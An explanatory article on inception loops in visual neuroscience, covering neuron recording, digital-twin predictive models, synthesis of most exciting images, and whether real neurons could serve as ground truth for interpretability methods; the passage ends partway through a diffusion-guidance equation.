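# Synthesizing the images that most excite visual neurons, and using real neurons to test interpretability methods

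## Visual neurons, predictive models and the question of ground truth

An inception loop is a neuroscience experiment to find the image that most excites a particular neuron. Experimenters record the neuron while an animal looks at thousands of pictures, then train an artificial neural network to predict the neuron's responses. They use the network to compute a new picture that should excite the neuron most, and show it to the same animal to test whether the neuron fires as strongly as the network predicted.

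Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside artificial neural networks, run the same computation on a unit of such a network and call it feature visualization. They have no counterpart to the step of showing the image to an animal. They already know the unit's response to the image, since the computation works by increasing that response, but they don't know whether the image helps explain how the unit responds to other inputs.

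### Recording a response

Neurons in the cortex signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and differ little from one another. The number and timing of a neuron's spikes change from picture to picture. Inception loops usually reduce the response to one number, the amount of firing in the half second or so after the image appears. This number is noisy, varying somewhat each time an animal sees the same photograph, so experimenters repeat images and average the responses.

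An electrode close to a cell picks up its spikes directly and with precise timing. Calcium imaging times spikes less precisely but covers more cells. When a neuron fires, calcium enters it and makes a fluorescent molecule inside glow brighter, and a microscope films the glow. According to *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits*, a review of the method, one field of view can hold hundreds to thousands of cells, including quiet ones. The film records spikes only indirectly, and it blurs their timing because calcium rises slowly.

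The accuracy of the recording depends partly on the molecule. In *Ocular dominance-dependent binocular combination of monocular neuronal responses in macaque V1*, the experimenters chose one whose brightness rises in proportion to firing between 10 and 150 spikes per second. They also found the same neurons again on later days, using bright or distinctively branched cells as landmarks. An inception loop needs this kind of tracking because fitting the network and computing the picture typically take a night, and the experimenters must find the neuron again the next day to use the picture.

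### Visual areas and receptive fields

Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex in V1, the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Neighboring V1 neurons respond to neighboring parts of the scene, so the area forms a map of the visual field. In monkeys and humans, the signals then travel through further areas, including V4, where many neurons respond to curves, textures or colors. They later reach inferotemporal cortex (IT), on the lower side of the temporal lobe, where some neurons respond to whole objects or to faces. Modelers use this order. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkey neurons, bases its model of V1 on the first layer of an image-processing network and its model of V4 on a deeper layer of another. This is consistent with earlier findings that later brain areas resemble later network layers.

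A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the scene in which light can change its firing. The term also covers the pattern of light and dark within the patch that does so. The textbook picture for V1 goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), and to an accident the year before, recounted in *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the period. Hubel and Wiesel were showing cats round spots of light and dark while they listened to single neurons over a loudspeaker, and the neurons stayed silent. Several hours into recording one cell, they slid a black dot into the projecting instrument and, in Hubel's words, "the cell went off like a machine gun". The edge of the glass slide had cast a faint straight shadow across the retina, and the cell was responding to a line at that angle rather than to the dot.

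From then on, Hubel and Wiesel used bars. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* describes how they projected light or dark bars onto a screen facing the animal and tested each eye in turn. They found that most V1 neurons respond to a bar in one region and at one preferred orientation, and they sorted the neurons into simple and complex cells. According to the criteria in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, a simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, roughly adds up the light that falls on them, and has excitation and inhibition that nearly balance under diffuse light. Hubel and Wiesel called cells that did not meet these criteria complex. A complex cell also has a preferred orientation, but its response depends much less on exactly where the bar falls.

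The usual mathematical description of a simple cell's receptive field is the Gabor filter, a patch of stripes that fades out toward its edges:

G(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are the image coordinates, rotated to match the filter's orientation. The cosine produces stripes with spacing λ and offset φ, and the exponential limits them to a patch of size σ and elongation γ.

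If a neuron were just a filter, finding its best image would be trivial. The neuron would multiply each pixel by the filter's value at that point, add up the products, and fire more the larger the sum. Among images of equal contrast, the sum is largest for the one with the same pattern as the filter, so the neuron's best image would be the same as its receptive field. The standard model of a complex cell is only slightly different. It squares and adds the outputs of two Gabor filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, and its best image is still a Gabor pattern, but with the stripes at any offset.

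Real V1 neurons follow these models only loosely, especially when the animal looks at natural scenes. Experimenters can recover a filter by showing random noise and averaging, but this method assumes that the neuron is linear and returns a filter even if it isn't. Testing images one by one doesn't solve the problem either, because a grayscale image of 64 by 36 pixels has 2,304 values to set, and a recording session has time for only a few thousand images.

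### One neuron through the loop

Researchers can get around this by searching with a predictive model instead of the real neurons. Such a model, also called a digital twin, is a network that predicts each recorded neuron's response to any image. Most have two parts. A shared core turns the image into a set of features, and a separate readout for each neuron weighs those features to predict that neuron's firing. The twin can be tested on as many images as needed and has no trial-to-trial noise. Most usefully, it is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in each pixel of an image would change the prediction.

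Neuron 7 is an imagined neuron in a mouse's V1. On the first day, the mouse sees 5,000 photographs for half a second each. Neuron 7 hardly responds to most of them but fires rapidly to a few, including a twig against the sky and the corner of a window. Overnight, the experimenters train the network on the photographs and the responses of all the recorded cells.

Then they freeze the network and change the image instead. They start from random noise, for which the model predicts a response of, say, 1 (in arbitrary units). The computer calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise the prediction, adjusts all the pixels slightly in those directions, brings contrast and brightness back within fixed limits, and repeats. After a few hundred rounds, the prediction levels off at 9. This procedure is called activation maximization, and the final image is the neuron's most exciting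 input, or MEI. For neuron 7, it might be a short curved stroke with a bright corner at one end. The definition includes the contrast limits because without them the computer could often raise the prediction just by increasing the same pattern's contrast.

The steps so far were all in silico, meaning they were run on the model. On the second day, the experimenters find neuron 7 again and show the mouse its MEI, mixed in with rival pictures at the same contrast: the best Gabor pattern, the best photograph and the MEIs of other neurons. If neuron 7 responds with 8 to its own MEI and 5 to the Gabor pattern, the model has predicted something that the Gabor account would have missed, about a picture the mouse had never been shown. If it responds to its MEI with only 2, the search has found a flaw in the model. This is a real risk because networks often fail on images unlike their training images,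 and a search for the highest possible prediction tends to end up among such images. The neuron might also respond more to its MEI than to the rivals, but still well below the predicted 9.

### Why AI safety researchers took an interest

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses seven ways neuroscience might make AI systems safer. The first is digital twins of the sensory cortex. The roadmap came out of the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder, and one of its authors, Andreas Tolias, had helped develop inception loops.

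The safety problem behind that proposal is brittleness. An attacker can alter a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that no person would notice, and an image classifier will confidently label it a microwave. Human vision is far more robust. Mineault and colleagues therefore propose to build twins of sensory systems, study the twins with interpretability tools to learn where the robustness comes from, and build it into AI. Their example is a twin of a primate's whole visual brain. They think good models of single neurons are feasible, and estimate that the recordings would take from hours to about a day, depending on the brain area.

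Copying brain activity directly into an AI system looks less promising, judging by simulations in the revised version of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). In these, a small network hardened against attack stands in for the brain, and a second network learns from it. With the least training data, a student that learned only the correct labels got 45% right under attack, while one that also matched the first network's internal activity got 62%. But a student trained directly on attacked examples, the ordinary defense, got 68%, and adding the matching to that defense gained at most about one point. The paper concludes that the direct route is rather narrow and that understanding the principles is more promising, which makes interpretability tools more important to the plan.

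A table in the roadmap pairs ten kinds of analysis in neuroscience with their counterparts in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. For instance, it pairs electrical stimulation of neurons with the deletion of units. In the row for receptive fields and preferred stimuli, it pairs inception loops with the calculation of maximizing stimuli for artificial neurons. These two methods match closely because they use the same optimization, but inception loops end with a measurement of real neurons.

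A box in the same chapter compares brains and artificial networks as objects of study, and artificial networks have most of the practical advantages. Researchers can read every weight and activation in an artificial network and feed it any input. In animals, nearly complete single-neuron recordings exist only for a small worm and the zebrafish, although one group has imaged up to a million neurons at once in mice. Researchers can also overwrite a network's activity at will or swap its layers, whereas neuroscientists have only crude means of reshaping a circuit. Because cortical neurons are noisy, many neuroscience methods are designed to make estimates from few trials, a problem that interpretability researchers don't have because artificial units are not noisy. Many brain circuits feed back on themselves, so they suit dynamical systems methods that fit today's language models poorly. Brains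 also have a few advantages. Similar neurons sit close together, single cells may mix concepts less than artificial units do, and biologists can compare related species.

Mineault and colleagues write that influence has mostly run from neuroscience to AI, and that AI researchers may already have absorbed much of what neuroscience has to offer. They call the reverse direction underexplored, and conclude that bringing a small set of proven interpretability tools into neuroscience is a promising avenue, "particularly when applied to digital twins".

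That plan is meant to benefit neuroscience, using tools that have already proved useful on artificial networks. Mineault and colleagues do not claim, in the chapters on digital twins and interpretability or in their recommendations, that neurons can be used to certify an interpretability tool. The nearest they come is a line in a list of opportunities that calls for new interpretability benchmarks based on neuroscience and cognitive science, and they do not say what such a benchmark would be.

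*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima and Beyeler, 2026) compared twins of mouse V1 that had the same training data and objective but differed in the design of the part that processes the image. Twins with comparable prediction scores could still differ substantially in how their internal units responded to standard patterns and in what could be decoded from them. An interpretability tool might therefore describe one twin's inner workings correctly without revealing anything about the mouse.

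### Something outside the model

Interpretability researchers want something to check their tools against. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks for a wider range of networks with known "ground truth" explanations, meaning explanations known independently of the method being tested. Networks that learn from data do not come with such explanations. The paper also asks for stress tests that would expose interpretability illusions, which are explanations that look convincing but are wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues count feature visualization among the methods that can produce compelling structure only weakly tied to the computation it should explain.

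Real neurons also lack a known ground truth. Hu and colleagues recall that neuroscientists once treated cells that respond to faces as an answer to how the brain represents objects. But knowing what such a cell responds to did not show whether the rest of the brain used its signal, or for what. Neuroscientists worked for decades to separate these questions by studying populations of neurons and the effects of silencing or stimulating them.

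An artificial unit's response to any image can be computed exactly, whereas a neuron gives noisy responses to a limited number of images. The unit's role may still be unclear, as a neuron's often is. But a neuron exists independently of the model that predicts its responses, so its response to a new image can prove the model wrong. It remains to be seen whether that is enough to test an interpretability method.

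## Recording responses and fitting the predictive model

On the first day of an inception loop, the experimenters choose which animal to record from and how, which pictures to show, how many of them to repeat, and what kind of network to fit. A session lasts a few hours at most, so repeating more pictures usually means showing fewer different ones.

### Neurons, pictures and repeats

Researchers can record from the most neurons in mice. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues imaged more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five awake mice. They used a two-photon microscope, which can film cells a fraction of a millimeter below the brain's surface. It scanned each cell about eight times a second, or about four times per picture. They defined each neuron's response as its total activity from 50 to 550 milliseconds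 after the picture appeared.

Experimenters who work with macaques often record with electrodes, which capture far fewer cells. In each session for *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) recorded about 50 V4 neurons and showed about 2,000 different pictures. They treated every session as a new set of neurons, and needed 44 sessions with three monkeys to collect responses to 78,000 pictures. But a macaque's visual system is much closer to a human's than a mouse's is, and a monkey can learn to hold its gaze on a spot, which is impractical to teach a mouse.

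Walker and colleagues showed 5,000 photographs once each and another 100 ten times each. Each photograph appeared for half a second, followed by a gray screen for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the 6,000 presentations took about an hour and a half. The repeats took a sixth of that time and added nothing to the training data, but the experimenters needed them to tell how much of a prediction error came from the model and how much from the neuron's own variability.

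In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) showed mice each picture for a fifteenth of a second, followed by a gray screen for the same length of time. They could show almost seven pictures in the time the 2019 experiment took to show one. Their training sets had about 27,500 to 47,900 pictures per mouse, and they still had time to show 500 test pictures up to ten times each. Adding training pictures improved their predictions a lot.

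Cowley and colleagues chose some of their pictures using models fitted to earlier sessions, picking those they expected to improve the next model the most. They also included "gaudy" images, synthetic pictures that had proved useful for training in earlier work. Models trained on these images predicted V4 responses better than models trained on random photographs. The published version, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026), describes the procedure as a loop that alternates between recording and training.

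### Learned and borrowed features

A predictive model has to turn pixels into features before it can weight those features for each neuron. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to get the features. The modeler can train the entire network on the recordings, or take features from a network already trained to recognize objects in photographs. In the second approach, the modeler freezes the trained network, runs the experiment's images through it, reads out the activity of a middle layer, and fits only a weighted sum of that activity to each neuron's responses.

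Borrowing features from a pretrained network suits macaque V4, where recordings are scarce and neurons respond to complicated patterns. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared features from 23 networks, each trained on a different vision task. Features from networks trained to classify what a picture shows predicted V4 responses best, while the choice of task mattered less for V1. Borrowing seems to help less in mice. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* (2024) cites a finding that pretrained weights offered little benefit there, and the best mouse model at that time had learned its features from recordings.

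Many modelers now combine borrowed features with training on the recordings. *Letting the neural code speak* continued to train the borrowed first layer of its V1 model on the recordings. Cowley and colleagues kept the borrowed layers of an object-recognition network frozen but trained a group of smaller networks on top of them. For the median V4 neuron, this combination explained 60% of the variance after correction for noise, compared with 45% for a weighted sum of the borrowed features alone.

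They then tried to replace the large network with a small one. A small network trained directly on the recordings explained only 11%, because it overfitted to chance patterns in the training data. So they used the large model to predict responses to 12 million photographs, trained the small network on those predictions, and deleted the filters that contributed little. The resulting network explained 55%, with a median of 164 filters per neuron. A small network can therefore describe a V4 neuron quite well, but there were too few recordings to train it on them alone.

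### The parts of the 2019 mouse model

Walker and colleagues trained their whole network on the recordings, and later mouse models have kept much of its layout. It has four parts.

The core is a stack of three convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters across its input and records how well each filter matches at every position. The first layer's filters cover 15 by 15 pixels of the image, which the experimenters had shrunk to 64 by 36. The next two layers apply smaller filters to the previous layer's output. After each layer, a nonlinear function compresses the negative values. Without it, the three layers would amount to a single linear filter. All recorded neurons share the core, so a filter that improves the predictions for one neuron is available to the rest.

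The readout connects the core to one neuron. It learns a single point, which stands for the center of the neuron's receptive field, and weighs only the features at that point. Weighing every feature at every position would require tens of thousands of weights, far too many to fit from 5,000 responses. The point is hard to learn because small moves give information only about nearby features, so the modelers also gave the readout blurred copies of the features, which carry information from further away.

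The other two parts deal with the mouse. Its eyes move, so a picture at a fixed place on the screen falls on different parts of the retina. A small network called the shifter converts the pupil's position, filmed by a camera, into one shift (Δx, Δy) for all the neurons' points. Another small network, the modulator, takes running speed, pupil size and the change in pupil size, which all track how aroused the animal is, and computes a gain for each neuron. The predicted response of neuron i is then

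r̂ᵢ = gᵢ · f( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ(xᵢ + Δx, yᵢ + Δy) + bᵢ )

where gᵢ is the gain, (xᵢ, yᵢ) the neuron's point, vⱼ the features there at blur level j, wᵢⱼ the weights on them and bᵢ a constant. The function f keeps the response positive.

### Training

Training adjusts all of these parts together to minimize the Poisson loss, averaged over neurons:

loss = r̂ − r · log r̂

Here r is the recorded response and r̂ is the prediction. The Poisson loss is smallest when the two are equal, and it penalizes the same error less when the response is strong. Predicting 2 when the neuron gave 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, while predicting 11 when it gave 10 adds only 0.05. Squared error would penalize both equally. The Poisson loss suits neurons because their responses tend to vary more when they are stronger, so an error of one spike is weaker evidence of a poor prediction when the response is strong.

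Walker and colleagues randomly split the 5,000 photographs into 4,477 for training and 523 for validation. After each pass through the training set, they checked how well the predictions correlated with the recorded responses to the validation pictures. When ten passes in a row brought no improvement, they went back to the best version, lowered the learning rate and continued until another ten passes brought no improvement. They also used the validation pictures to choose details of the design, such as how strongly to penalize rough filters. The 100 repeated photographs were a fair test because they weren't used in any of these steps. The team trained four copies of each network from different random starting weights. They also trained a linear version, with the nonlinear functions removed from the core, which predicted the neurons' responses less well than the nonlinear network.

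### The noise ceiling

Even a correlation as low as 0.35 between predicted and recorded responses may be close to the best that any model could achieve. Suppose that neuron 7's average response varies from picture to picture with a variance of 4, and that its responses to any one picture vary around their average with a variance of 12. The total variance is 16, and the quarter of it that the pictures cause is called the explainable variance. A model that predicted the average response to every picture exactly would still correlate with single responses at only √(4/16) = 0.5. This limit is neuron 7's noise ceiling, and a model that scores 0.35 has reached 70% of it.

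Experimenters don't know a neuron's true averages, so they estimate the ceiling from the repeats. Walker and colleagues used the average of nine of the ten responses to each test photograph to predict the tenth, and called the correlation between the prediction and the tenth response the oracle. For neuron 7 the oracle would be about 0.43 rather than 0.5, because an average of nine noisy responses is still somewhat noisy. The model that scores 0.35 would reach 81% of the oracle.

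Across all neurons in the five mice, the network reached 77.8% of the oracle. By the same arithmetic, this figure slightly overstates the network's performance, especially for noisy neurons. It is the slope of a line fitted through all the neurons, which gives reliable neurons more weight. For this comparison, the modelers held the behavioral inputs at their average values, because a network that uses running speed and pupil size could in principle outperform an oracle based only on repeated pictures.

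Many later papers instead report the fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEVE, which Du and colleagues compute as

FEVE = 1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

If a model's mean squared error for neuron 7 is 13.2, noise accounts for 12 and the model for 1.2, so the FEVE is 1 − 1.2/4 = 0.70. A score based on correlation must be squared before it can be compared with a FEVE. The 2019 score of 77.8% becomes roughly 0.61, but the comparison is still approximate because FEVE also falls when predictions are too large or too small overall, and correlation doesn't.

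### How much recording a model needs

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues gathered scores from ten studies of V1 and V4 and plotted them against recording time. The points followed an S-shaped curve:

FEVE = σ(a · log t + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here t is the recording time, and a and c are constants to be fitted. With natural logarithms and a equal to 1, a model that explains 50% would need four times as much recording to explain 80%, and four times as much again to explain 94%.

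They extended the curves to estimate how much recording time a model would need to explain 80% of the explainable variance on average. The estimates were 26 hours for macaque V4, 3 hours for macaque V1, and 8 hours for mouse V1. A single session with temporary electrodes lasts three to four hours, so collecting enough V4 data would require implanted electrodes or calcium imaging over several days.

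Mineault and colleagues warn that the studies used different pictures and processed their data differently. They also call the estimates a best case, because the test pictures closely resembled the training pictures. That caveat matters for inception loops, because synthesized images may look little like photographs.

Recording hours are also only a rough measure of how much data a model has to learn from. Du and colleagues reached a FEVE of 0.73 in mouse V1 with imaging sessions of two to three hours, which compares well with the estimate of 8 hours for 0.80. They attribute the improvement over an earlier mouse dataset, which gave 0.44, to cleaner recordings and to using about 30,000 training pictures rather than 5,000.

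More recording can't make up for the wrong features. If a core lacks what a neuron responds to, the readout has nothing to weigh, and the score levels off below 1 however long the session. From simulations, Mineault and colleagues derived a second formula for this case:

FEVE = R²core · σ(a · log t + b · log R²core + c)

R²core is the largest share of the variance that any readout could explain with a given core. If it is 0.6, the model can never explain more than 60% of the variance, and it also learns more slowly because the unexplained part of the response acts as extra noise. Borrowed features may have a low R²core because they weren't chosen for the neurons being modeled. The formula closely matched published results for mouse V1 with several fixed cores.

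A core trained on recordings improves far more slowly with more data than the readout does. In the fit to the mouse data, the coefficient on the logarithm of the amount of data was 0.15 for the core and 1.13 for the readout. But the core can learn from any neuron in the same area, including neurons in other animals, whereas a readout needs recordings of its own neuron.

### A shared core for many mice

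Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained such a core. A foundation model is a network trained on so much varied data that it can be adapted to a new case with little additional data. They trained theirs on over 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, recorded from about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas of eight mice. It has the same four kinds of parts as the 2019 model but predicts activity from moment to moment, using a core that carries information forward from earlier frames. The model also traces light rays from the screen to a model of the retina to calculate what the mouse's eye received.

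They then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to four new mice, using between 4 and 76 minutes of video for each. For comparison, they trained complete models on each new mouse alone. They scored both kinds of model by correlating predictions with average responses and dividing by the noise ceiling. The individual models needed more than 60 minutes of training data to bring the median neuron's score above 0.65 in every mouse, while the models with the shared core needed less than 30.

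The savings were larger on stimuli that neither kind of model had trained on. With 16 minutes of natural video, the shared core could predict responses to drifting Gabor patterns, which look little like natural video, at 0.55. Individual models needed over an hour of video to do as well. The shared core also did better on still photographs, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of drifting dots. In a separate test on three mice, the experimenters measured each neuron's preferred orientation in both the animal and the model. For the most sharply tuned neurons, about a ninth of the total, the two differed by a median of 4 degrees. These results partly address the caveat about test pictures that resemble training pictures, although none of these stimuli had been optimized to excite a particular neuron.

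Using a shared core helps most when recording time is short and can't be extended. In MICrONS, a project to map the wiring of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, the experimenters recorded the neurons for about 42 minutes per scan before the tissue was cut up for electron microscopy. Models trained on single scans had median scores between 0.48 and 0.65. With the shared core, the medians rose to between 0.58 and 0.76.

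Du and colleagues found almost no benefit from fitting many neurons together, but they had tens of thousands of pictures for every neuron, enough to learn most of its features from its own responses. The slight advantage of pooling disappeared once they gave each single-neuron model a first layer trained on all the neurons. Pooling probably matters most when there is little data from each animal, as is usual in an inception loop that must finish overnight.

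Wang and colleagues also tested some of their design choices. Removing the eye-position correction lowered accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the part that handles running and pupil size lowered it by 2.8%. The Poisson loss performed 9.6% better than squared error.

### Prediction scores in 2025 and 2026

In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained the largest model of mouse visual cortex so far, using 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. It beat the winners of Sensorium, a public competition to predict mouse responses, scoring 0.37 against 0.33 on the 2022 main task and 0.33 against 0.29 on the 2023 main task. These scores are correlations with single responses, not corrected for noise, so even a perfect model of neuron 7 would score only 0.5.

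| Model | Neurons | Score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willeke and colleagues, 2026 | Mouse visual cortex | 0.37 and 0.33 | Correlation with single responses, uncorrected |
| Du and colleagues, 2025 | Mouse V1, reliable neurons | 0.73 | FEVE |
| Du and colleagues, 2025 | Macaque V1 | 0.56 | FEVE |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | 0.58 to 0.76 | Median correlation divided by noise ceiling |
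| Cowley and colleagues, 2023 | Macaque V4 | 0.60 | Median variance explained, corrected for noise |

The scores in the table can't be ranked against each other because they use different measures and different neurons. The 0.73 covers only the neurons whose responses depended clearly enough on the picture, about half of those recorded. A linear model scored 0.31 on the same neurons, so most of the network's improvement over it comes from nonlinear features. Surprisingly few layers are enough. Two convolutional layers scored 0.71 in mice and matched four layers in macaques.

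Willeke and colleagues found that their model's predictions kept improving with more recordings, but hardly improved beyond 80 million parameters. Even with 323 recording sessions, models of mouse cortex still seem to be short of data, whereas language models have mostly gained from growing larger on huge datasets.

A high score also doesn't show that the model works the way the brain does. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined the internal workings of Wang and colleagues' foundation model and judged it only a "partial digital twin" because it processes stimuli differently from the mouse. For synthesis, however, it matters more whether the model predicts the right response to an image far outside its training set.

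### Signs that a model is unfit for synthesis

An inception loop needs an accurate model of one particular neuron, and high average accuracy across thousands of neurons doesn't guarantee that. In *Letting the neural code speak*, the experimenters kept only neurons whose predicted responses to new pictures correlated above 0.4 with their average recorded responses. That left 84% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of the V4 neurons.

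A single neuron's score is also an average, taken over test pictures, few of which excite the neuron much. Walker and colleagues ran 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the size and position of each neuron's MEI, through their model. On average, only 1.6% of them produced more than half of the response predicted for the MEI, and only 0.04%, or two photographs, produced more than three quarters. At that rate, a test set of 100 photographs would contain one or two above half and usually none above three quarters. A model could get those one or two badly wrong and still score well, even though the search for an MEI relies on its predictions of strong responses. The Poisson loss adds to the problem by penalizing an error of a given size less when the response is strong. It therefore makes sense to compare predictions and recordings separately for the few test pictures that excited the neuron most.

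Comparing retrained copies of a model is another way to check its predictions. Cowley and colleagues note that each network in their group overfitted the small training set differently, so averaging them improved the predictions. If several copies make similar predictions for photographs but different ones for a synthesized image, the recordings were not enough to determine the neuron's response to that image, and the high prediction may be due only to one copy's starting weights. Walker and colleagues guarded against this by optimizing each image on all four copies at once.

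Agreement between copies of a model is weaker evidence, because the copies share a design and a training set and can make the same mistake. The compact V4 models of Cowley and colleagues predicted that synthesized images would excite the neurons more than the best of 500,000 photographs, but the neurons tended to respond about equally to both. The experimenters concluded that the models were overconfident about images unlike natural ones, and suggested adding such images to the training set.

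## Computing the image: gradient ascent, constraints and search on the neuron itself

With a trained model, finding a neuron's most exciting input becomes a maximization problem. If f(x) is the predicted response to image x, the experimenters want

x* = argmax f(x), with mean(x) = μ and SD(x) = c

The mean of the pixel values, μ, is the image's brightness, and their standard deviation is a common measure of contrast. Subtracting μ from every pixel leaves a vector whose length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Fixing the contrast fixes this length, so the search compares patterns of equal length.

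### Two neurons with two pixels

Problems with two-pixel images are small enough to solve by hand. With so few pixels, a brightness limit would leave almost no choice of image, so the only constraint in these examples is that the image has length 1.

The first neuron is linear, with weights 3 and 4, so its response to an image (x₁, x₂) is 3x₁ + 4x₂. For an image of length 1, this equals 5 times the cosine of the angle between the image and the weights. The response is highest when the angle is zero, which gives the image (0.6, 0.8) and a response of 5. Gradient ascent approaches the same image in steps. Starting from (1, 0), where the response is 3, the computer adds a tenth of the gradient (3, 4) and gets (1.3, 0.4). Scaling this back to length 1 gives (0.96, 0.29) and a response of 4.0. The next step gives 4.6, and later steps approach 5. Almost any other starting image leads to the same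 result.

The second neuron's response is x₁² + x₂², which equals 1 for every image of length 1, so no image is better than any other. The gradient (2x₁, 2x₂) points in the same direction as the image. Each step therefore only lengthens the image, and the rescaling undoes that change, so the search returns the image it started from.

The standard complex cell behaves the same way, with x₁ and x₂ as the outputs of its two Gabor filters. Different starting points lead to Gabor patterns with different stripe offsets. Anyone who saw only one of these images might think the offset mattered to the neuron.

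Repeating the search from different random images can reveal such a case. Walker and colleagues got nearly the same MEI every time, and inferred that their neurons had few obvious invariances (changes to an image that leave the response the same). But they computed MEIs only for neurons that a linear model also predicted fairly well, which probably excluded many complex cells, because linear models predict those poorly.

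### How the search exploits errors in the model

So far the model has been exactly right. Suppose instead that the two pixels had the same value in every training photograph, as neighboring pixels nearly do in real ones. The linear neuron then responds with 7 times that shared value. A model with weights (10, −3) predicts all of these responses perfectly, because 10 − 3 is also 7. The model predicts a response of 10.4 to its best image, (0.96, −0.29), but the neuron's actual response is 1.7.

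An image of 64 by 36 pixels allows many more errors of this kind. Most involve fine-grained patterns, because photographs contain little contrast at fine scales, so the model has little to learn from there. Unconstrained ascent adds up many such patterns into an image that looks like noise. This image excites the model strongly but may barely excite the cell. The attack that makes a classifier label a chihuahua as a microwave exploits the same weakness. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, describe this as overfitting to the model's idiosyncrasies and expect more of it in the complex models that areas like V4 require.

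One remedy is to allow only smooth images. In the two-pixel example, that means equal pixels, (0.71, 0.71). The flawed model correctly predicts that the neuron will respond to this image with 4.95, which is almost its maximum. Another remedy is to average several trained copies of the model. A second copy with weights (−2, 9) fits the photographs just as well, but the neuron would respond to its best image with 3.3. The average of the two copies has weights (4, 3), and the neuron would respond to the best image for those weights with 4.8.

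Smoothing can also do harm because, like any constraint on the image, it is partly a guess about what neurons respond to. A neuron with weights (4, −3) responds to a difference between neighboring pixels, so the smooth image would produce a response of only 0.7 rather than 5.

### The 2019 algorithm

Walker and colleagues used both remedies. For each neuron, their program did the following:

1. It started from an image of random noise.
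2. It calculated the gradient, meaning how the predicted response would change with each pixel, in four trained copies of the network, and averaged the results.
3. It weakened the fine-grained part of this gradient by multiplying each spatial frequency (ωx, ωy) by a factor proportional to (ωx² + ωy²)^(−α), with α = 0.1. At this setting, stripes ten times as fine kept 63% as much of their strength.
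4. It added the gradient to the image.
5. It blurred the image with a filter that became narrower from one round to the next.
6. It repeated steps 2 to 5 until the image settled.

The blur starts wide because fine-grained noise is strongest and most dependent on the starting image in the early rounds. Once the overall shape is in place, a narrower blur lets detail through. The experimenters had no principled way to set α and chose it by looking at the images it produced. An experimenter who expects V1 neurons to prefer clean shapes could easily pick a value that produces them.

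Walker and colleagues set all the images to the same brightness and contrast after the search. For a linear neuron, doing this in every round would give the same result, because the best pattern is the same at any contrast. But a nonlinear neuron may respond most strongly to one pattern at high contrast and another at low contrast. Rescaling only at the end can then miss the best image at the final contrast, while rescaling in every round, as in the example of neuron 7, searches for the best image at that contrast.

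The resulting MEIs contained sharp corners, checkerboards, speckled textures and curved strokes. The team also ran the procedure on the linear version of the network, for which the best image is the linear receptive field. These linear images had less fine detail than the MEIs. Both sets went through the same smoothing, so the extra detail must come from what the nonlinear network had learned. The second day of the experiment tested whether it had learned this correctly.

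An MEI fills the whole frame, although the neuron responds to only part of it. To find that part, the program marked the pixels that differed most from the average gray and drew the smallest convex outline around them. It softened the edge of this region, replaced everything outside with gray, and ran the masked image through the model. It then kept trimming a thin layer from the edge and rerunning the model until the predicted response fell below 90% of its value with the untrimmed mask. Experimenters can crop a photograph to the final outline to compare it fairly with the MEI.

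### Searching among a generator's images

Blurring removes fine noise, but it doesn't make an image look like anything an animal might see. A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a generator can produce. A generator is a network G that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image, and the search looks for the best code:

z* = argmax f(G(z))

The computer can calculate gradients through the generator as well as the predictive model, so ascent works as before.

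Much of this work uses a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a color image of 256 by 256 pixels. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes how it was trained. The generator learned to reconstruct photographs from the activity they produced in a late layer, with 4,096 units, of the object-recognition network CaffeNet. It was also trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its images from real ones. Most generators of this kind, known as generative adversarial networks, have only the second type of training and start from random codes. Given codes that weren't used in training, this generator can produce mixtures of contours, spots and textures that resemble no object, which is useful for neurons that don't respond to whole objects.

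The generator also has flaws that can appear in the results. Some of its images contain a patch of a characteristic shape, always to the right of center, whatever the search was maximizing. An experimenter who didn't know about the patch might mistake it for something the neuron responds to.

### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used one trained on photographs, and at each step they also adjusted the picture to raise the neuron's predicted response.

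At step t, the diffusion model estimates the noise ε(xₜ, t) in the current picture xₜ. The method replaces this estimate with

ε̄ = ε(xₜ, t) + λ∇E(x̂₀)

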